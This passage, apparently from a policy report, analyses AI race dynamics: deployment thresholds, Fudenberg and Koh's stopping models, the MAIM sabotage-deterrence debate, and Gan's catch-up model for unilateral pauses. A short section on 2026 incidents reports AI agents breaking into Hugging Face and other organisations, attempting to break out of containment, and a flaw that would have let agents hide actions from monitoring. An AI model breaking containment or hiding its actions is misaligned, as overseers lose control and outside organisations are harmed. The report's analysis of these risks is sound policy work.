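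### When the size of the catastrophe counts again

The cancellation also depends on what the rival does if a developer waits. In Tan's model, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting gives up the prize without reducing the danger.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much depends on the payoff from waiting. If a state holds back from a nuclear first strike and the peace lasts, it survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. Striking first is then worthwhile only if V, now the value of a successful strike, exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p, where p is the chance of success. With the numbers used above, this threshold rises from 37.5 when D is 100 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, so a larger catastrophe is a stronger deterrent because holding back avoids it.

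The result also changes if the rival is some way behind. Tan assumes that safety research makes systems safer at a diminishing rate: p = 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, p reaches 0.80 after 3.2 years and 0.844 half a year later. Suppose the leader is ready to deploy at 0.80, while its rival needs another six months and will have reached 0.844 by then. By waiting, the leader reduces the danger to itself from 20% to 15.6%, even if the rival deploys as soon as it can. The leader's deployment threshold is then 18 if D is 100 and 68 if D is 1,000. Waiting reduces the danger only if the rival uses the six months to make its system safer.

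Waiting may also lead the rival to wait. Suppose V is 30 and a developer is sure to be first if it deploys now. If both sides wait until p reaches 0.95, each has an even chance of being first. The table leaves out any losses from delay.

| D | Deploy now | Wait while the rival deploys | Both wait | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival waits is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 4.25 | 58% |
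| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | −40.75 | 9% |

When the catastrophe is ten times as bad, a developer needs far less confidence in its rival before it is willing to wait. If p′ is the probability of safety after both have waited, the required chance is

(pV − I) / ((p′V − I)/2 + (p′ − p)D).

D matters here only because p′ is higher than p. If nobody used the delay to make the systems safer, D would cancel out again, and waiting would not be worth it however much the two sides trusted each other.

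This example assumes the chance that the rival waits, whereas *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out what the rival would do. In its model, two companies improve their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger comes from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both have stopped, and they can keep earning money from what they have already built.

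At some point the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a company whose rival has already stopped. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop as well, so neither goes past that point. In one example from this model, further progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 0.8 when the two are level, with 0.3 coming from a more valuable product and 0.5 from taking business from the rival. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 0.2 and grows over time. Both companies stop by time 3.5 at the latest, when the risk has reached 0.8. If the risk starts at 0.4, they stop by 1.7, and if it starts at 0.8, they never begin. Competition still does harm, because the companies would stop at 1.0 if they could not take business from each other. But a greater danger makes them stop sooner, whereas in Tan's model it changes nothing.

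This result requires each company to see quickly when the other stops. Otherwise, a company that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may go somewhat too far. Distrust can also keep them racing. In a version of the model where each company fears that its rival may be a type that never stops, endless racing is the only outcome when trust is low.

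*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models companies that can slow down without stopping, each choosing its speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and there is danger whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. If it is high, keeping pace is the only equilibrium.

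Two evenly matched companies both prefer pacing to racing when the risk of disaster from racing outweighs the growth they give up by pacing. Suppose their profits grow by 6% a year if both race at top speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Slowing to match it reduces their growth by 3 percentage points a year, so both prefer pacing if racing brings a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 3% a year. This alone doesn't make pacing stable, because each company might still gain by breaking away. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even when it advances almost as fast as the companies can, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk.

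Some company heads say their own choice depends on what others do. *Racing to Ruin* quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Amodei has since argued that a full pause is undesirable, so his answer is better evidence that he wants developers to slow down together than that he wants them to stop.

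Which model fits depends on whether a rival can respond before the leader has won. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies earn profits continuously and can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that sees its rival stop can stop too, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that sees its rival break away can speed up to catch it. Frontier companies are in roughly this position today, since they release new AI models often and no release has locked in an advantage. In Tan's model, the winner takes everything with a single deployment. The race would look more like Tan's model if the first company or state to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage before anyone else could react. Developers might then hold back for years because of the danger but ignore it at the end, when their systems were most dangerous.

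### Whether a limited disaster would slow the race

Tan expects a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable accident, to have little effect. Some people hope such an accident would frighten developers into slowing down, as Chernobyl changed attitudes to nuclear power. Tan's examples are a trading agent that sets off a financial crash, an AI system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid, and terrorists who use an open model to make a new pathogen. Any of these might convince developers that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect the deployment threshold. If each developer also thinks itself safer than its rival, a larger D raises the saviour premium and speeds up the race. His one exception is a disaster that leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for unsafe systems.

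This argument assumes that a warning shot changes only developers' estimate of D, but an accident may also show that AI systems are less likely to be safe than developers believed. In the original example with D at 100, suppose an accident lowers everyone's estimate of p from 0.8 to 0.5. The deployment threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, because the prize is less likely to materialise. A developer whose system is worth 15 would have deployed it before the accident but now holds it back. However, the break-even threshold rises from 37.5 to 120, so the suicide region becomes much wider. A developer whose system is worth 30 still deploys it, and now expects to lose 45 instead of 6. A warning shot can therefore delay deployment even in Tan's model, though developers who deploy anyway take a worse gamble.

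The incidents of 2026 offer a first, limited test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). In September, another of its models gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, blocked their internet access and repaired flaws that its agents had found while trying to break out. That same month, Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support.

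So the companies did not simply carry on, but OpenAI's pause fits better with an accident being evidence about p than with its being evidence about D. The company found weaknesses in its own systems, worked on them and resumed training within weeks. Its competitors could have drawn a different lesson, because evidence that OpenAI's agents were hard to contain gave any company that considered itself safer another reason to get ahead. Their leaders' support for a slower pace suggests that they did not draw this lesson, although voicing support takes little sacrifice.

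None of these incidents did damage on the scale of Tan's examples, and no company faced the decision he models, which is whether to deploy a system that would win the race outright. It is also uncertain how much safer the pause made OpenAI's systems. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several further vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

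## When a lead provokes sabotage or attack

The developers in the last section responded to a rival by deploying sooner. A developer too far behind for this to help can try to stop the leader instead. A state can do this through sabotage or war, and a company can use milder means.

### Why the leader's promises do not help

A state that is about to gain a decisive advantage could promise not to use it against its rivals. The rivals have little reason to believe the promise, because nobody can make the state keep it once it has the advantage. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), identified it as one reason states fight even though a deal would leave both better off.

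In this invented example, two states share an income of 100 in each of three decades. If they go to war, each loses 10 and the winner takes all the income from then on. At first they are equally strong, so each can expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 from a war at the start. Splitting the income evenly for three decades gives each 150, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose that after the first decade one of them will be certain to win any war, and will then take everything. Even if the rising state handed over all of the first decade's income, the declining state would get only 100, so the declining state attacks at once, and each gets 140. The rising state would gladly have promised an even split, worth 150 to it, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

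A smaller shift in power can make a deal possible. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50% to only 60%, the declining state could still expect 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 from a war over the last two decades. The rising state therefore has to leave it at least that much, and can also give it up to 100 in the first decade. In this example, peace breaks down only if the rising state's chance of winning will exceed 75%. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of conflict, including preventive war, to large, rapid shifts in power.

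An intelligence explosion could be such a shift. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, expects superintelligence to come more slowly, in many small steps, to arrive in some fields long before others, and to take years to turn into usable goods and weapons. Rivals could then adjust to each step. Fearon, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that nuclear forces could survive even superintelligence. That would also leave room for a deal, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has something to bargain with, however far behind it is in AI.

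Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments. That would come too late for a state that must decide whether to attack before its rival has AGI. Verification can show that the leader is not acquiring the advantage, but it can't make a promise about later conduct binding. An agreement therefore has to limit what states develop before any of them reaches AGI, because nobody can enforce limits on what the winner does afterward.

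### When sabotage pays

A state that distrusts the leader still has to decide whether sabotage is worth the trouble. The condition below is this report's own simplification. Sabotage pays if

A rival has reason to sabotage the leader when (chance that sabotage works) × (chance that the leader would otherwise cross the threshold) × (loss to the rival if the leader crosses it) > (cost of sabotage).

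Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of working. Without it, the leader has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold, in which case the rival would lose 45. The expected benefit of sabotage is 0.5 × 0.4 × 45 = 9, so the rival attacks if it expects to lose less than 9 from the operation itself, any retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

A single intelligence report can quickly change the rival's estimate of the middle term, the probability that the leader will cross the threshold. Suppose the rival thinks the leader is equally likely to be far from the threshold, with a 10% chance of crossing it, or close to it, with a 70% chance. The rival's overall estimate is then 40%. The table shows what the rival does with and without reliable intelligence.

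| What the rival knows | Chance of crossing | Expected benefit | If the cost is 8 | If the cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 40% | 9 | Sabotages | Holds back |
| The leader is far away | 10% | 2.25 | Holds back | Holds back |
| The leader is close | 70% | 15.75 | Sabotages | Sabotages |

A rival with reliable intelligence attacks half the time, whether the cost of attacking is 8 or 10. Without intelligence, it always attacks when the cost is 8 and never attacks when the cost is 10. Better information therefore protects a leader that is far from the threshold if the rival would otherwise have attacked, but endangers a leader that is close to it if the rival would otherwise have held back.

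*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that China will probably follow American AI development closely and that American security is probably not good enough to prevent it. It adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese government could therefore know a great deal about an American project and still think it unlikely to reach superintelligence.

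### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose MAIM, deterrence through threats of sabotage, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. They argue that no major power will let a rival pursue AI dominance unopposed, because a rival that controls a superintelligence can dominate everyone else, and one that loses control of it endangers everyone. They therefore expect other states to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and a state that anticipates this has less reason to start one.

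Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because each could disrupt the other's projects fairly easily. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) support this claim by arguing that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. They argue that protecting all of this would take so much time and money that the developer would fall behind.

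The threats form an escalation ladder, rising in severity from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. A state that objects to a rival's project would start near the bottom to show that it is serious while leaving the rival time to stop.

The proposal also includes measures to limit escalation. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid hardening them against sabotage. They would also let each other check what the data centres were doing, using devices that report chip locations and inspections that use AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments will be slow to accept such inspections without pressure, and that the threat of sabotage would provide it.

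The claim that MAIM already exists is only partly convincing. American and Chinese data centres probably are vulnerable, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it and takes it seriously. Mazarr sees little sign of this. American officials and AI executives assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complain that Hendrycks and colleagues don't make clear whether they are describing the world or recommending a policy. A reply below the article concedes that this could have been clearer.

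### Whether rivals can see enough to act

Since each state must judge how close its rivals are, MAIM depends on good intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states will have it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are incomplete measures of progress, because a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025.
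- A breakthrough could come and take effect before a rival's intelligence service understood it.
- At least a dozen American labs work on frontier AI, some at several sites, so there is a lot to watch.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, especially since a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also steal its methods.

Both false alarms and missed warnings are dangerous. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and took it for a bid for superintelligence, it might attack without cause. If it missed a new model design, it might not act until too late. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side tries to attack first because it thinks the other will attack if a breakthrough seems near.

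Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on and misjudge each other, and consider sabotage, even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that MAIM's transparency measures would make mistakes rarer.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A leader has a reason to hold back only if holding back makes sabotage less likely. If its rivals can't tell whether it is holding back or racing, they will attack about equally often either way, and the leader might as well race. Agreed inspections would help, though they can also raise false alarms.

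### Where to draw the red line

AI improves in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war or crosses a line as obvious as a nuclear missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, it is hard to say when China should act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *Superintelligence Strategy* does name a line, an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully automated AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to do so. If Abecassis turns out to be right, they would draw the line earlier and enforce it with inspections.

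Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the power grid. Courts also apply imprecise words such as "reasonable" every day. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. They expect talks between governments to make the line more precise over time, and think that if talks fail, a state can use mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

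The comparison with the power grid is weak because taking down a grid is a single hostile act that everyone can see, whereas handing research over to AI happens gradually and inside a company. People at one company might still approve each experiment while AI systems did everything else, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to distinguish this from full automation. The governments that are supposed to enforce a line against recursion may therefore find it hard to tell when a developer has crossed it, even if the developer's own staff can tell easily.

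### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. It might also spread its work over many sites or move it underground. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Sabotage is less valuable to the rival if it only delays the leader briefly. In the example above, the expected benefit was 9, assuming that successful sabotage averted the whole loss. If the delay gives the rival only a one in three chance of escaping the loss, the expected benefit falls to 3.

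The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Suppose a project would certainly succeed without interference, success is worth 45, and the state would lose an investment of 10 if the project were sabotaged. If sabotage works half the time, going ahead is worth 0.5 × 45 − 0.5 × 10 = 17.5, while stopping is worth 0. The threat deters this state only if sabotage is more than about 82% likely to work.

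A rival could reach an 82% chance of stopping the project by trying repeatedly. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would give it an 87.5% chance. But each attempt uses resources and risks retaliation, so a threat to keep trying may be hard to believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop every project. A state that protects its data centres against sabotage has less money for research, which slows it down. If rivals tie their threats to the riskiest methods, it may choose safer ones. If it hardens its project while refusing to negotiate, its rivals learn what it intends. These benefits are modest, however, if a single project survives and wins a decisive advantage.

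Wildeford and Delaney also fear escalation. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war through sabotage. Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the benefit of sabotage. If an attack has a 1% chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 1,000, it adds 10 to the attacker's expected loss, more than the expected benefit of 9.

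### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes several times, for much the same reason they might attack an AI project. These attacks usually damaged their targets, but their effect on the programmes varied.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which Iraq had bought from France. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) finds that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The strike took away Iraq's easiest route to a bomb, but it made the government more determined and its work harder to detect. The new programme had to take a slower technical route and was badly run, yet ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. United Nations inspectors dismantled it after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

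In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for the Syrian government to deny that anything important had happened. This is the best case for sabotage, but Syria depended on foreign help and fell into civil war in 2011, so the strike may not fully explain why it apparently never rebuilt.

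Iran's nuclear programme survived repeated attacks. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more. Unknown attackers also killed several of its nuclear scientists. In 2015, Iran accepted close inspection and limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the limits. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025. American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years, and international inspectors could no longer say where more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were.

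Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Judging by that record, an attacker can expect to delay a programme but may lose the ability to monitor it. The 2015 agreement limited enrichment while it lasted and let inspectors see what Iran was doing. Earlier sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but sanctions also helped, and we can't easily separate their effects.

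A short delay could matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons development. Iraq needed years to build a bomb, so losing six months would have made little difference. The same delay could erase most of the seven-month American lead over China. But a saboteur that overtook its victim would then be the leader, and the victim would have the same reason to attack it. AI projects are also easier to copy than nuclear ones. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, but the developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere, and its researchers still know how to build them.

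None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* also notes that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. They did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States, then the strongest state in the world, chose to accept a shift in power even though its rival did not yet have the bomb.

### Whether MAIM needs the nuclear comparison

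The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating response. Under MAD, neither side gains by striking first because each can retaliate even after being hit, whereas under MAIM a state enforces its threat by striking first.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that MAIM may lack all of them. They include a clear red line, visible attacks, knowledge of who attacked, certainty that a response will succeed, and a shared understanding of the rules. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He and his RAND colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near paranoia.

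According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the comparison with MAD was only meant to help explain the idea. MAIM doesn't need a secure ability to retaliate, because a state sabotages a project when it sees a threat, not after an attack. The victim also doesn't need to know who did it, since the prospect of sabotage makes a project less attractive either way. They add that MAD has lasted even though the world never fully met its conditions. They think MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

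Dropping the comparison with MAD answers many of the listed objections, but it also means that MAD's record can't be used as evidence that MAIM would work. A government that is unsure what its rival is doing has a reason to wait under nuclear deterrence, because it can still respond later, whereas under MAIM it may lose its chance to respond if it waits. Anonymous sabotage also leaves a developer unable to tell what it would have to do to prevent the next attack, because it doesn't know who attacked it, or even whether its training failed by accident.

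### How likely a preventive attack is

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI, which correspond to different parts of the sabotage condition. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so the chance of crossing the threshold would seem small. Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. Striking data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and the resulting harm to the attacker could be enormous.

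They think war is possible. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger because China and the United States could already go to war over it. Secret cyberattacks are another risk, because a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems, and both sides might then expect to win.

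A government's beliefs about AI may matter more than the technology in determining whether it attacks a rival. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper shows that the odds of an attack depend heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter adds that advisers who tell leaders how much AI could change the world might lead them to prepare for it, but might also give them a reason to attack.

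Warnings about loss of control can make an agreement more attractive, but they can also make the lack of one more dangerous. The effect probably depends on whose AI project a government fears. A government that fears its own project has more reason to hold back, while one that fears a rival's, whether because of domination or loss of control, has more reason to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the allies of whoever is ahead to worry about loss of control.

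Researchers at RAND propose reducing the danger by making attacks less likely to succeed. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States also disperse, conceal and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. In the example, if better protection cuts the chance that sabotage works from 50% to 20%, the expected benefit of sabotage falls from 9 to 3.6.

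Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening because rivals most fear a project that nobody can stop. Hardening also takes time, and a rival that sees it begin may attack before it is finished, which is another commitment problem. If Mazarr is right that AI will shift power slowly, rivals can tolerate well-protected projects and resilience is the better policy. If one side could leap ahead within months, hardening is more likely to provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In either case, concealment makes an agreement harder to verify.

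### What companies can do to a leader

The commitment problem is milder between companies, because governments can enforce their promises to each other. A leader can sign contracts that courts will uphold, and competition authorities can stop it from abusing its position. A follower can also buy a stake in a rival before the race is decided. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, so it would lose less if Anthropic won. None of this would help if a company gained such a large advantage that its own government could no longer control the company.

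In its 2018 charter, OpenAI voluntarily promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. No outsider can enforce this promise, and OpenAI decides which projects qualify.

Companies also try to slow or catch up with their rivals, often through governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some copyright rules, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that persuades its government to restrict chip exports can set back foreign competitors far more than it could on its own. It can also try to hinder domestic competitors by lobbying for rules that suit its own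 products or by going to court, as Musk did when he sued OpenAI in 2024.

Hiring a rival's researchers slows the rival and speeds up the company that hires them. In 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Copying a rival's model narrows the gap without slowing anyone down. According to the reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a state's theft of a model is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Distillation has a similar effect between companies. It may violate a company's terms of service, while stealing the model is a crime.

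The sabotage condition helps explain why moves like poaching and lobbying are so common. If such a move costs a company only 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, it is worthwhile once the leader has more than about a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, so companies don't need good intelligence about a rival before they act. These moves rarely stop a leader, but they carry little risk of provoking anything worse than secrecy, lawsuits and higher salaries.

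A company's lead is more dangerous when a foreign government sees it as a national bid for dominance. The data centres that states might attack mostly belong to companies, which cannot deter a foreign state by themselves. An American company that raced ahead to beat its American competitors could provoke China to act against the whole industry, including the companies that had held back.

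## How long one developer can slow down alone

A developer that is ahead could stop work on new capabilities, move people and chips to safety research, and start again before anyone passes it. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to study and correct their models. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks. How long a leader can slow down alone depends on how fast its rivals would catch up.

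### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a race between two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, a, each month. The follower also learns from the leader, for example by reading its papers or distilling its models, which Gan calls diffusion. He assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month, so the follower learns a lot when it is far behind and almost nothing when it is close. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is a + δG.

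When the leader stops, the gap therefore closes quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops. At that moment, u is the ratio of what the follower learns from the leader to what it finds out for itself. If u is 4, 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, has been keeping pace, and has a u of 4. If we measure progress in months at the old pace, G₀ is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133. T is then (ln 5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

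| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left, in months of progress | Follower's speed, compared with its old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 30% |
| 12 | 0.0 | 20% |

The follower covers two thirds of the distance in the first six months. By the end it has almost nothing left to copy and advances only as fast as its own research allows. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would keep its old pace and catch up in six months.

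In the full version of the model, research speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows. In this version, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, and the catch-up time is again 12 months.

These 12 months are an assumption, though. Gan took them, along with a lead of four to eight months, from *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for domestic regulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. Gan then calculated how much the follower must be learning from the leader for both figures to be true. The share is 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured it directly. ChinaTalk's estimate of the Chinese lag without American work to follow suggests that diffusion matters a great deal, but we can't calculate the share from it. If the share were 50%, a follower six months behind would catch up in 8.3 months.

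### How slow a leader can go

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the simple version of the model, the follower never overtakes a leader whose speed is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. The follower eventually overtakes a slower leader, unless the leader finishes the race first.

In the example, a is 20% of the old pace, so a leader that drops to half speed stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from six months of progress towards 2.25. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12. A leader that drops to a tenth of the old pace falls behind after about 16 months.

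In the full version, a leader that normally puts half of its computing power into capability research can cut that share to about 0.86% and still keep its lead. The figure is so low partly because Gan assumes steep diminishing returns, where quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. If the leader cuts the share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

A leader can gain time if its work becomes harder to copy or if the follower's own research slows. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's research by a quarter, which export controls on chips might achieve, lengthens it to 13.5. A government can restrict chip exports, but a company has to rely mostly on better security and on publishing less.

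### What the time buys, and how some rules backfire

Gan's race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader finishes in 18 months, with a 75% chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe along the way. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats the 75% as the upper end of a range. The knowledge gained from a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at each later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

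The follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table gives the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe under several rules the leader might adopt. In the middle column, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. In the last column, both countries continue until they finish.

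| Rule for the leader | First to finish ends the danger | Both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months, moving research computing to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of computing for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 0.85% of computing for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
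| Pause for 12 months, giving all computing to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Use only models from some months ago for research | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on the risk in any month | 97% | 99% |

A 12-month pause brings the risk down to 29% if the leader uses it for safety research, compared with 71% if the leader spends it serving customers.

With the follower racing, the last two rules increase the global risk. The risk ceiling raises it from 80% to 97%, and the rule about older models raises it to 87%. If we ignore the follower, the same rules lower the danger from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. Both slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up and has highly capable, less safe models of its own for longer, so its contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under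 the rule about older models. A low, steady research budget does better because it spreads the delay over the whole race.

The ranking depends heavily on whether the leader's victory ends the danger from the follower's AI. If the victory has no effect on that danger, a 12-month pause barely helps, and the slowest rule in the table becomes the best. The leader could then do more by sharing what it learns about safety. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a 12-month pause falls from 94% to 47%.

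These numbers all describe an invented scenario between two countries, and Gan says they are not estimates of national capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. They also depend on the assumed length of the race. After the best pause the leader can take alone, the remaining risk is 29% in an 18-month race and 49% in a 36-month race. The scenario also fixes the follower's conduct in advance, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies could respond to a rival that slowed down. The backfiring rules are best read as a warning that a rule which makes one developer safer can make the world less safe, not as a forecast that risk ceilings will do so.

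### When the rivals are companies

American companies have smaller leads over each other than the United States has over China. The table applies Gan's simple formula to leads of different lengths.

| Leader's lead | Follower learns 20% from the leader | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 months | 1.4 months | 2.0 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months | 6.0 months |
| 6 months | 6.7 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months |

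In Epoch AI's results for mid-June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were about a week apart. Even if 80% of the second company's progress came from the leader, the leader would have lost first place within about two weeks of halting completely.

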